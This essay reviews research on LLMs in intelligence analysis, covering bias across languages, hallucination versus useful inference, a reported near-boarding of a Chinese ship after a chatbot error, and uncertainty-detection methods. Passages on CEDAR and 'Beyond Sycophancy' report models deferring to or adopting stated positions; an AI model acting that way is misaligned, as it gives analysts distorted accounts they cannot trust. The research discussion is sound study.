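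*NewsLens* (2026) uses a method similar to simulated dialogue. It instructs several LLM agents to read the news from set ideological positions, then maps where they disagree and what both sides leave out. Its result is the disagreement itself, which suits an analyst who wants to know what is in dispute, whereas most systems that make models debate are meant to reach agreement on the right answer. But agents built on the same model share its training, so a fact the model never learned will probably be missing from both sides and from the list of omissions.

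The techniques also differ in how accurate the model has to be. When it plays devil's advocate, it only needs to make a strong argument, which the analyst can check against the evidence. Red team analysis requires it to represent faithfully how someone else thinks, and the analyst may have no way to check that. A convincing imitation of a general could be worse than none if it rests on stereotypes.

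### How accurately LLMs speak for others

The evidence is mixed, and the best results are for people with long public records. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) had four LLMs play each member of the parliament and predict their 2024 votes. The predictions reached a weighted F1 of 0.80. The models did better when they reasoned in open text before answering, and they had trouble with members whose views were far from the models' own leanings. This difficulty is a serious limitation for intelligence work, because analysts most need help with people who think differently from them and, quite likely, from the model.

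Results were worse in a 2025 study of Bangladesh, *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*. It gave LLMs personas defined by religion, gender and political affiliation and asked them culturally specific questions. Real people with those characteristics scored higher than the models in every category.

A model can also take a country's side without representing its views well. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave four models neutral descriptions of historical events and asked them to choose one of two opposing national accounts, call both correct, or call both misleading. When told to answer as a "Chinese patriot", the models chose the Chinese account of US–China disputes in 93 to 100 percent of cases. But in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, a 2025 comparison of ten Chinese and ten American models,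 giving the models a Chinese persona made their answers to two surveys of values only slightly less American.

These findings are compatible. A model can answer as a Chinese patriot just by recognizing which of two statements favors China, but to answer a survey as Chinese people do, it has to know what they think about family, authority and fairness, including where they disagree. An analyst who asks an LLM for "the Chinese view" may therefore get the official position and mistake it for public opinion.

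Bias could also mislead an analyst who is forecasting what a government will do. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that LLMs often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. An analyst who asked one of these models to reason as the Chinese government might get answers that are too cautious, although the benchmark tested recommendations rather than forecasts. The models tested are now old, so the direction of the bias may have changed in newer ones.

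Small changes in wording can also change a model's answer. *MillStone* (2025) describes earlier research in which LLMs' apparent cultural views changed with the format of a question, and a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others. Models asked to take a perspective also answered more erratically than humans. An analyst should at least ask the same question several ways before relying on the answer.

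A stronger test would use opinions that the models cannot have seen in training. SimulacraBench's *Benchmarking AI's Ability to Augment Development Data* (2026) does this in a contest that tests how well AI represents hard-to-reach populations. The contest uses unreleased survey data from UN agencies and the World Bank, covering about 40,000 people in 14 countries. An intelligence agency could run a similar test with private polling.

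### How language and origin change the answer

Two analysts can ask the same model about the same war and get different answers because they write in different languages. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, half favoring Russia and half favoring Ukraine, in 112 languages. Ten repetitions produced 67,200 ratings. The score, on a scale from −100 to 100, was average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones.

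The models leaned toward Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The score was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. Countries whose languages produced relatively more pro-Russian answers tended to have a more favorable public view of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). They also tended to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies.

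Chupilkin suggests that information warfare may have shaped the training text in each language, but doesn't trace the answers to particular texts. LLMs' weaker performance in some languages could also explain some of the pattern. The score closest to zero, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little written material online. A model that processes the statements poorly will agree with both sides about equally, which would look like a shift toward Russia. Poor performance can't easily explain the results in Russian or Mandarin, since LLMs are trained on plenty of text in both.

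The evidence about China is more direct. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. According to Chupilkin's summary of their research, Chinese state-coordinated media appears in training data, and further training on it can shift a model's answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues also found more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This cross-country result is a correlation, but the training experiments make a causal explanation much more plausible.

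A model's country of origin is a less reliable guide to its bias. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) asked models to describe political figures in the six official UN languages and found that moral judgments differed between models from different regions. Yet in Salnikov and colleagues' tests, GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, chose the American account over the Soviet one 64 percent of the time. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, chose the American account of US–China disputes in 31 percent of cases and the Chinese one in 21 percent, and most often called both correct. The Chinese models in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* also answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Models from different countries can differ and still all lean toward American views, perhaps because they learn from much of the same text.

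Salnikov and colleagues' figures call for some caution. The US–China comparison rests on 14 events, each tested three times, and other LLMs drafted some of the accounts before the researchers revised them. A model that chooses one side's account also isn't necessarily biased, since that account may be more accurate.

Instructing GPT-4o-mini to give an unbiased answer had little effect on its preference for the American account over the Chinese one, which went from 81 to 83 percent. Swapping the country labels had a much larger effect. The share of answers in which it called both accounts misleading rose from zero to 43 percent, which suggests that the model was responding to the names of the countries as well as the arguments.

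An agency should test a model in the languages its analysts use. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which compared five models in three languages, concludes that English-only tests give incomplete evidence about a multilingual model. Answers given in different languages still differ after translation, according to *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025). An analyst who asks in English about a Russian-language debate may therefore get a different account than a colleague who asks in Russian, even if both read the answer in English.

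### The dispute over a neutral government model

People who want the government to use unbiased models disagree about what that means. Some think a model should give competing positions equal weight, while others think it should follow the evidence even when the evidence favors one side. Chupilkin's statements show how these views can conflict. One statement is that Ukraine's internationally recognized borders support its claim to Crimea, and its counterpart is that Russia's historical ties support Russia's claim. A model that agreed equally with both would be even-handed, but it would give a poor account of international law. Whether NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the war is more open to argument, and a model that gave only one answer to that question would leave out a real dispute.

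In July 2025, 21 months after IARPA wrote BENGAL's definition of bias, President Trump issued the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favor of dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order also calls for exceptions, as appropriate, for national security systems, so it may not apply to many of the models that intelligence agencies use.

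The best argument for the order is that developers do sometimes distort a model's output while trying to improve it. Kim and colleagues cite Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced output biased in a way its developers had not intended. A government that relies on a model for facts has good reason to object to such distortion. The main argument against the order is that singling out one set of ideas as dogma is itself a political judgment. A company that wants federal contracts may then adjust its model to suit the administration. The rule on developers also covers only intentional choices, while most of the leanings in the experiments above probably came from training text that nobody chose for its politics.

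Ghosh and Wilson, like Resnik, doubt that a neutral model is possible. They argue that researchers should distinguish a leaning from the harm it causes. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* raises concerns about efforts to make models ideologically "unbiased", because whoever defines the term could use it for political ends. *Perspective Dial* defines a perspective as biased "if it is undesirable", which leaves open who decides what is desirable. In an intelligence agency, the officials whose policies the analysis is supposed to inform could make that decision, which would conflict with ICD 203's standard of political independence.

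BENGAL's two aims avoid some of this dispute. A team can measure how far a model departs from a stated collection without claiming that the collection is neutral, and an analyst can ask for Moscow's view without wanting the model to be biased toward it. The agency still has to choose the collection and the perspectives, and an analyst can challenge those choices only if the agency discloses them.

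## Hallucination and the inferences analysts need

BENGAL's second topic is hallucination, which means sentences that are false or have no evidence behind them. IARPA wants software that catches these sentences but still lets a model draw good conclusions that its sources don't state, and the two goals conflict. Fortune (2024) reported that Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, recommended treating LLMs as a "crazy, drunk friend" who can be insightful but also makes things up. By then, thousands of analysts were using Osiris, a CIA system that writes annotated summaries of open-source material.

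### False statements and unsupported ones

An unsupported statement can be true, and a supported one can be false. Suppose an analyst gives an LLM a single cable, which states that a reactor shut down in May for repairs. The cable has the month wrong, and the reactor really shut down in April. The model could write any of these sentences:

| Sentence | Supported by the cable? | True? |
|---|---|---|
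| The reactor shut down for repairs. | Yes | Yes |
| The reactor shut down in May. | Yes | No |
| The reactor shut down in April. | No | Yes |
| The reactor shut down in June. | No | No |

Software that compares the summary with the cable will pass "May" and reject "April". Rejecting "April" is reasonable because the analyst has no source to cite for it, and the model may have guessed it. But a summary that passes the check can still be wrong.

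Researchers separate the two kinds of error by what they compare the output with. In Adams's article, Hakkani-Tur calls a hallucination factual if it contradicts knowledge about the world, and a faithfulness hallucination if it contradicts what people have said in a conversation. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) use a slightly broader category for errors against a document, which includes unsupported additions as well as contradictions. For example, if the model wrote that the reactor had shut down "for the third time this year", it would be adding a detail that the cable neither supports nor contradicts.

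*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) defines faithfulness as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", which covers both factual accuracy and faithfulness to a source. Because some definitions combine the two, a team that reports fewer hallucinations needs to say which kind it counted. Faithfulness to a source is usually easier to check in intelligence work, because the analyst has the document but is still trying to find out the truth about the reactor.

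### The argument against strict grounding

The draft technical description for *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Restricting an LLM to statements that a trusted source supports reduces hallucination.
2. Good analysis includes conclusions that the sources don't state.
3. Therefore, the restriction also blocks correct and plausible conclusions.

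IARPA offers no data for any of this. Other researchers' work, none of it known to be BENGAL-funded, helps to test it.

Grounding probably reduces hallucination. Atasoy and colleagues describe an earlier system, RAG-HAT, that finds the unsupported parts of an answer and has a stronger LLM correct them, which leaves fewer unsupported claims. However, they note that models hallucinate even when retrieval has supplied the right evidence, so a rule that claims must be supported needs some means of enforcement. They asked two small LLMs, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find unsupported content in 1,835 summaries of news articles. Their judgments matched the datasets' human labels 86 to 89 percent of the time.

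Some of the disagreements came from errors by the human annotators. Two of the researchers reviewed 141 summaries on which the models and the human label did not all agree. In 44 of these, both models had flagged something the annotators accepted, and the reviewers sided with the models in 43. In another 40, both models had accepted a summary the annotators rejected, and the reviewers sided with the models in 27. The reviewers could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. Even so, the results suggest that people miss unsupported claims in short news summaries, and that strict grounding removes only the hallucinations its checker can detect.

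Most of an analyst's job is to draw conclusions that go beyond the sources. IARPA describes this a little loosely. It writes that good inferences are often not "(straightforwardly)" based on ground-truth evidence, and one of its suggested subtopics is making valuable inferences in the absence of such evidence. An inference with no evidence at all would be a guess, so IARPA presumably wants conclusions that the evidence supports even though no single document states them.

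Grounding may block such conclusions, depending on how strict the rule is. Suppose one report states that 40 trucks left an ammunition depot on Monday, and another that 30 left on Tuesday. A rule that allows only quotations would block the sentence "70 trucks left in two days." A rule that allows whatever follows logically would permit that sentence, but would still block the one a commander would want to read, "The army is probably emptying the depot."

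Some tests of hallucination count conclusions that don't follow logically from a text as errors. *BenHalluEval* (2026), a set of tests in Bengali, includes four types of deliberately wrong answer to questions about a text. One type contains an invented fact, such as a name or date, and another contains a conclusion "that cannot be logically inferred" from the text. Read literally, this standard would count the sentence about emptying the depot as a hallucination, like a made-up date. A model trained to do well on the test might learn to avoid such inferences as well as invented facts.

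Many tests also avoid the problem altogether. Atasoy and colleagues chose news summaries partly because a model can take the information directly from the article without interpreting it, which makes hallucinations easier to detect. This suits their purpose, but a model could get a perfect score on such a test without ever drawing a useful inference, so the test wouldn't measure how much useful inference is lost when a model must stay strictly within its sources.

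IARPA's argument also relies on the assumption that one rule must cover the whole output. An agency could instead require a source for every statement of fact and allow inferences that no document states in a separate part, each with its supporting evidence. ICD 203 already requires human analysts to separate evidence from judgment. But the model would have to label its inferences correctly, and someone would still have to judge whether they were sound.

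### An example with 20 claims

Suppose an LLM summarizes a set of reports on a missile factory in 20 claims. Twelve of the claims appear in the reports, including one that the factory added a night shift in March. Five are sound inferences. For example, the model infers from the night shift, higher power use and extra rail traffic that production is rising. The other three are made up, including the name of a new director. Assume for now that the reports are accurate and all five inferences are true.

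The summary is then 85 percent accurate, because 17 of its 20 claims are correct. If software deletes every claim that the reports don't state, 12 claims remain and accuracy rises to 100 percent. But the software has also deleted the summary's analysis, which made up five of the 17 correct claims, or 29 percent.

Whether the deletion is worthwhile depends on how much harm an invention does. If a correct claim adds 1 point and an invention subtracts c points, the full summary scores 17 − 3c and the filtered one scores 12. The filtered summary scores higher when c is above about 1.7. A false claim about a missile factory could easily do far more damage than that. But the inferences are probably worth more than the stated facts, which the analyst could have read in the reports. If each inference is worth 4 points, the filtered summary scores higher only when c is above about 6.7.

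A better filter would assess each unstated claim instead of deleting them all. If it kept four of the five inferences and let one invention through, the summary would have 17 claims, 16 of them correct. It would be 94 percent accurate and would retain 94 percent of the correct claims. Or the software could delete nothing and mark the eight claims that aren't in the reports. An analyst with time to check all eight would end up with all 17 correct claims, but one in a hurry might ignore the marks.

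A BENGAL team working on this problem should therefore report both the share of invented claims its software removes and the share of sound inferences it keeps. Software can score well on the first measure by deleting everything doubtful, or on the second by deleting nothing. The second measure also requires people to judge which inferences are sound, and they don't always agree.

### How people and models judge what is likely

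Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, compared how people and LLMs rate conclusions that are likely but not certain. They split each of 105 items from COPA, an existing test of commonsense reasoning, in two to make 210 pairs of sentences, such as "A drought occurred in the region" and "The crops perished." For each pair, 25 to 30 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely the second sentence was, given the first. Eight LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated each pair 30 times using the same guide to the scale.

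The models mostly agreed with people about conclusions that were very likely or very unlikely. They agreed less about conclusions in between, because they rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale. GPT-5 avoided this range least, but even it seldom chose the very middle. A new group of people rated 30 of the pairs, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the original averages, so the human ratings weren't just noise.

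This matters for both parts of BENGAL's problem. If people would give a conclusion a 55 percent chance and a model gives it 90 percent, an analyst may get a guess presented as a firm judgment. If the model gives it 10 percent, software that deletes unlikely claims will remove an inference worth considering. The IC's scale has a band for "roughly even chance", but these models would apparently seldom use it.

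The raters also disagreed most about conclusions with a medium chance of being true, and there was no pair for which they closely agreed that the chance was medium. A team that asks three experts whether an inference is sound may therefore find that they agree on the easy cases but split on the ones that matter. Recording the spread of their answers would be more informative than forcing a yes or no.

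Kamath and colleagues also found that the models' ratings almost never varied as much as people's. But they compared many people with one model asked repeatedly, and one person asked 30 times would probably be fairly consistent too, which makes the gap less worrying. The test's everyday situations have no correct answer, so it measures agreement with people rather than accuracy. It also leaves out reasoning from an effect back to its cause, which an analyst does when asking why the trucks left the depot.

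### CEDAR

CEDAR (Characterizing, Explaining, and Defending Against Risks for LLMs), the BENGAL project at Columbia and Illinois, addresses this conflict. According to Adams, the researchers want to measure and reduce hallucination while preserving implicit inferences. They plan to work on question answering, summaries and dialogue in several languages, and part of the project covers more than text.

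The Illinois team is exploring four remedies. One is to measure a model's uncertainty, so that it can admit when it doesn't know. The other three seem to address different sources of error:

- **Knowledge updating** means managing carefully how developers update a model and distribute the new information. This could help with factual errors, for instance when a model still names a general who has since retired.
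- **Memory-augmented LLMs** keep a store of information outside the model. The researchers want to govern that store actively instead of just adding to it, which might stop an early mistake from resurfacing throughout a long conversation.
- **"System 2" thinking**, named after the psychological term for slow, deliberate thought, has a model simulate plausible outcomes before it acts. The team plans to use energy-based models, which give each combination of, say, a situation and an outcome a score that is low when the two fit together well.

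The last of these has the most to do with inference. A system that compared several explanations for the trucks leaving the depot might show that a routine inspection fits the evidence as well as preparations for war do. But a simulation depends on its model of the world, and a model with little information about a particular army could produce detailed and convincing nonsense. Preserving good inferences is the project's most distinctive aim, but Adams does not report how the team will test whether its tools do so.

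CEDAR has reported a finding about dialogue. Hakkani-Tur told Adams that LLMs make up speakers' names and details of conversations and fill gaps with assumptions nobody stated, and that they do this more in longer dialogues. The researchers also found that models are more likely to agree with earlier statements attributed to humans. Adams's article doesn't name the models or give numbers for this effect, so readers can't judge its size.

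Suppose a colonel claims in an intercepted conversation that a bridge is intact, and a drone operator's automated feed later reports it destroyed. A model with this tendency may defer to the human and write that the bridge is intact. Reporting that the colonel said so would be faithful, so agreement is a problem only when the model adopts a claim it should have attributed or questioned.

CEDAR is trying two ways to avoid this. One flattens the dialogue into a list of statements, which the model treats as facts, and the other attributes the statements to software agents instead of people. Either could reduce deference to a speaker, but both remove information that an analyst needs. How much to trust a report that the bridge is intact depends on whether it came from the colonel or the feed, and the IC's sourcing rules require analysts to describe their sources. The tool would have to keep the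 original attributions and restore them in the summary. Flattening could also lead the model to treat a joke, a lie or a rumor as fact.

Two studies from July 2026, neither known to be BENGAL-funded, suggest how to test the finding further. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) showed models the same answer attributed to no one, to a numbered person, to named peers and to a panel of experts. Comparing the first two conditions shows whether adding a speaker increases conformity. As the title indicates, most of the conformity appeared without one. If this also holds in CEDAR's dialogues, replacing humans with agents would fix only a small part of the problem, since the model would still tend to accept whatever claims the text contains.

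*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) attributed positions on moral questions to the model itself, another person or a stranger. Models adopted a position far more often when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgment, but the effect was much weaker in the five newer models. Moral questions differ from facts about bridges, and the study didn't test CEDAR's comparison between humans and agents. But the weaker effect in newer models suggests that the team should repeat its experiment on current models before building a tool around the result.

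### The report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, describes the best-known case of a chatbot's error reaching military commanders. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The case has no known connection to BENGAL.

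An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The system combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which went out to the military.

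Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the intelligence. They called off the operation after finding that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

The public accounts don't show whether the chatbot invented its answer or reasoned badly. If, for example, the manifest listed only tractor parts and the intercepts never mentioned weapons, then the chatbot invented the nuclear components. But the manifest might instead have listed vacuum pumps, which are used in both food processing and uranium enrichment, and an intercept might have mentioned a buyer under sanctions. Concluding that the pumps were for a weapons program would then have been a bad inference from real evidence, or perhaps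 a reasonable one that happened to be false. The system could also have mixed up two ships.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the chatbot "made up a conclusion" and uses the word "hallucination". Schuler and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) say only that it misidentified the cargo. That error is at least as consistent with bad inference as with invention, so "hallucination" may be misleading here.

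The failure to verify the report is much better established. Officials discovered the error once they examined the report, before anyone boarded the ship, so somebody with the right access could probably have discovered it before the aircraft took off. Neither the analyst nor the commanders who began preparing the operation caught it.

The second use of AI may have made this worse. Ynet notes that military decision-makers are used to treating that report format as reliable. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people evaluated LLM answers over three rounds, similarly found that fluent, coherent language made errors harder to spot. The chatbot's first answer may also have included a "possibly" that was lost in the formatting. If so, the most damaging mistake was an editing error, which a better reasoning model wouldn't necessarily have prevented.

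CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and Ynet reported that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The accounts don't include the manifest, the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Maritime Executive reported that CNN's sources also described comparable past errors, but outsiders can't estimate how often such errors happen without knowing how many AI-assisted reports were correct.

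A strict grounding rule might well have stopped this report, since smugglers rarely declare nuclear weapons components on a manifest. For the same reason, it would stop a correct report about a real shipment. Requiring the chatbot to mark the claim as an inference and show the entries behind it would have handled both cases better, though someone would still have had to read the entries. According to Schuler, the military and the IC have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

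### Is hallucination inevitable?

IARPA also invited teams to study the theory of hallucination, including whether it is inevitable. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* cites an argument that LLMs would hallucinate even if developers removed the mismatches in their training data. Two mathematical papers from outside BENGAL go further, though they prove less than their titles suggest.

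Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat an LLM as a program that answers every question, and call any incorrect answer a hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalization. They number all the models and all possible questions, then define a set of truths in which the correct answer to question n differs from the answers that models 1 through n give. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, and model 50 about every question from the 50th onward. The list of models can be infinite, provided a program can generate it, so adding better models doesn't help.

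The proof is valid, but it constructs the correct answers specifically to make the models fail, so it doesn't show how often an LLM will be wrong about real ships and reactors. For any finite set of questions, a program could store the correct answers. The proof's definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, although an analyst would usually welcome that answer from a model that doesn't know.

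Kalai and Vempala (2023) give a more practical result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. If many of these facts appear only once in the training data, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things really occur, has to give those missing facts some probability. But it can't tell a true birthday it has never seen from a false one, and there are far more false ones. Most of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods. Roughly,

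h ≥ s − m

where h is the rate of hallucination, s is the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once, and m measures how badly calibrated the model is. (The full version subtracts some small terms as well.) If 20 percent of the birthdays appear once and the model is well calibrated, it will get at least about 20 percent wrong. Intelligence work is full of facts like this, including the names of minor officials and the dates of meetings.

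Kalai and Vempala later argued, with two other researchers, that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. It applies to a model that keeps producing facts, and a model can decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they blame much of the problem on tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses will always do at least as well on such tests as one that answers "I don't know". They propose penalizing wrong answers by t / (1 − t) points, so that answering raises a model's expected score only if its probability of being right is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure.

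This reply is convincing for questions of fact, and the limit on birthdays matters less when a model is given the relevant document. A program that only copied sentences from the document would never add an unsupported claim, but it would also never draw an inference, which brings back the problem that BENGAL started with. Some errors of inference are inevitable, since a conclusion with an 80 percent chance of being true will be false one time in five, but a false conclusion is a hallucination only if the model leaves out the word "probably". If the five inferences about the missile factory each had an 80 percent chance of being true and were independent, the probability that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

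## Detecting confident errors

An LLM's estimate that an inference is 80 percent likely helps an analyst only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the inferences it rates this way are true. Many LLMs are not well calibrated. Heng Ji, one of CEDAR's co-leaders, told Adams that overconfident hallucinations "look identical to confident correct answers" and that current methods miss them.

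The Illinois half of CEDAR is trying to find such errors by watching how a model's answers change as sampling becomes more random. The team has described the idea but doesn't appear to have published results. The numbers below therefore come from other research, none of it known to be BENGAL-funded.

### Stated confidence and agreement

In this research, confidence means an estimate of the probability that an answer is right. A model is uncertain when it spreads its probability over several different answers. ICD 203 instead uses "confidence" to mean the quality of the basis for a judgment.

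The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90 percent confidence and gets 42 right, or 70 percent. It gives the other 40 at 60 percent confidence and gets 24 right, or 60 percent. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

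A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. This model got 66 answers right, so its ECE would have been zero if it had stated 66 percent confidence for every answer. AUC addresses this problem, here by comparing the confidence of right answers with that of wrong ones.

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for one, but these estimates are often too high. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were up to 19.5 percent more confident in their own answers to grade-school math problems than in answers framed as a user's. GPT-5.2 chose a round number 94 percent of the time when rating its confidence from 0 to 100, according to *Rescaling confidence* (2026). Newer models have the problem too. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), a GPT-6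 model judging one type of hallucination was right less than half the time, and its average confidence was 31 points higher than its accuracy.

Another way to detect confident errors is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. This agreement can differ greatly from the model's stated confidence. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, ran a small forecasting model on 296 questions at ten temperatures. As the temperature rose to about 1.6, the share of answers matching the model's most common one fell from 66 to 30 percent. Its stated confidence stayed near 50 percent throughout, and its accuracy stayed near 37 percent.

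### Entropy over meanings

Counting agreement is harder than it sounds, because a model can give the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, deals with this by comparing meanings. It works in four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question, say, ten times at a temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A smaller model checks whether each answer implies the other. "It restarted in March" and "The restart was in March" go together. "It restarted in spring" goes in another group, because March implies spring but spring doesn't imply March.
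3. Divide the number of answers in each group by ten to get its share, pᵢ.
4. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Suppose that in five of ten answers a reactor restarted in March, in three it restarted in April, and in two it never shut down. The entropy is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464, or about 1.49 bits. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 3.32 bits, the maximum. Software flags any question whose entropy is above a chosen threshold.

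If all ten answers are March, the entropy is zero, even if the reactor restarted in April. The calculation uses only the model's answers, so it can't distinguish consistently correct answers from consistently wrong ones.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) therefore also records the probability the model assigned to each token of its answer. A model may repeat "March" every time while assigning the word a fairly low probability. But this check also fails if the model assigns a high probability to its mistake.

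### Errors that survive resampling

Such mistakes can persist when a model is asked the same question again. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) took confident hallucinations from two models, Mistral and Qwen, and sampled new answers to the same questions. At temperatures up to 0.5, 82 to 86 percent of the new answers repeated the same false name or other detail. At 0.7, Mistral repeated it 68 percent of the time and Qwen 72 percent, while the correct answer appeared less than 7.1 percent of the time. At a temperature of 1, the models repeated the error less, but their text became incoherent instead of correct. These percentages cover only errors selected for being confident, so they don't show how common such errors are.

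*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested whether several detectors' scores track the correctness of answers or their consistency. It compared scores for right and wrong answers, then for answers that stayed the same and answers that changed when the prompt changed. The scores tracked consistency more closely. In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that most methods of measuring uncertainty in LLMs essentially sort answers into clusters and cannot detect whether any cluster is true.

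This criticism is right about what the methods measure, but detecting inconsistency can still be useful. Many model errors vary from one sample to the next, and semantic entropy catches a good share of them. However, an agency shouldn't treat a low entropy score as evidence that an answer is true.

### Consistency trajectories

The Illinois team's method also measures how agreement changes with temperature. Suppose a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten to each of two questions at a temperature of 0.3. Both sets of answers have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so a detector using only that temperature would treat them alike. At 1.2, agreement might fall to 85 percent on the first question and 35 percent on the second. The team calls this change in agreement a consistency trajectory, and the steep fall suggests that the model only weakly favored its answer to the second question.

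Hakkani-Tur told Adams that the shape of the trajectory distinguishes six states of knowledge. Adams's article names them without defining them, but their names suggest something like this:

| State | Agreement as temperature rises | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable knowledge | Stays high | Right |
| Stable misinformation | Stays high | Wrong |
| Lucky guess | Starts high, then falls | Right |
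| Fragile misinformation | Starts high, then falls | Wrong |
| Uncertain yet correct | Low throughout | Right |
| The model doesn't know | Low throughout | Wrong, or no clear leader |

On this reading, the six states produce only three patterns of agreement, and each pattern covers both right and wrong answers. If agreement falls or is low throughout, an analyst should check the answer anyway. The problem is greater when agreement stays high, because stable misinformation then looks just like stable knowledge. Hakkani-Tur acknowledges to Adams that no method can currently detect a model that is confidently wrong at all temperatures.

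The article, however, calls that case "fragile misinformation", probably because the labels for stable and fragile misinformation were swapped by mistake. An error that persists at every temperature is stable in the ordinary sense, and *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses "fragile" for answers that a model repeats consistently until something disturbs them. *KScope* (2025), which sorts models' knowledge into five states, calls persistent errors "consistent wrong knowledge".

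Researchers don't use such terms uniformly, so only a paper from the team could settle the matter. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) applies "confabulation" to errors that recur however the question is phrased. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) use the word for nearly the opposite, arbitrary answers that can change with the random seed.

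Hakkani-Tur also said that the method outperforms standard approaches using entropy, but Adams gives no figures. The method generates ten answers at each of five temperatures, or 50 per question, so a fair comparison using similar compute would also calculate entropy from 50 answers.

Two other studies give some reason to doubt the value of sampling at several temperatures. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that higher ones produced more varied answers but didn't consistently improve detection. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) improved both calibration and detection by tuning a single temperature setting, which takes much less computation than sampling at several. Neither result refutes the Illinois idea, which uses the change between temperatures,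 but the team still has to show that it works better than a single well-chosen temperature.

### Looking outside the model's answers

Hakkani-Tur's statement that no method can detect the worst case is fair for methods that only resample one model, but probably too strong for methods that use other evidence. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh et al., 2026) compared answers from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten long-answer tasks. When one model kept giving the same answer, the other models disagreed with that answer more if it was wrong. Adding this disagreement to the usual measure improved the choice of which answers to withhold.

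The method needs only the models' text, so it would work with commercial LLMs whose weights are private. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) suggests the gain may be modest for strong models. Across 586 teams of well-matched models, pooling the answers raised AUC by about 2 or 6 percent on average, depending on the baseline. Models that learned the same falsehood from the same websites will also agree with one another.

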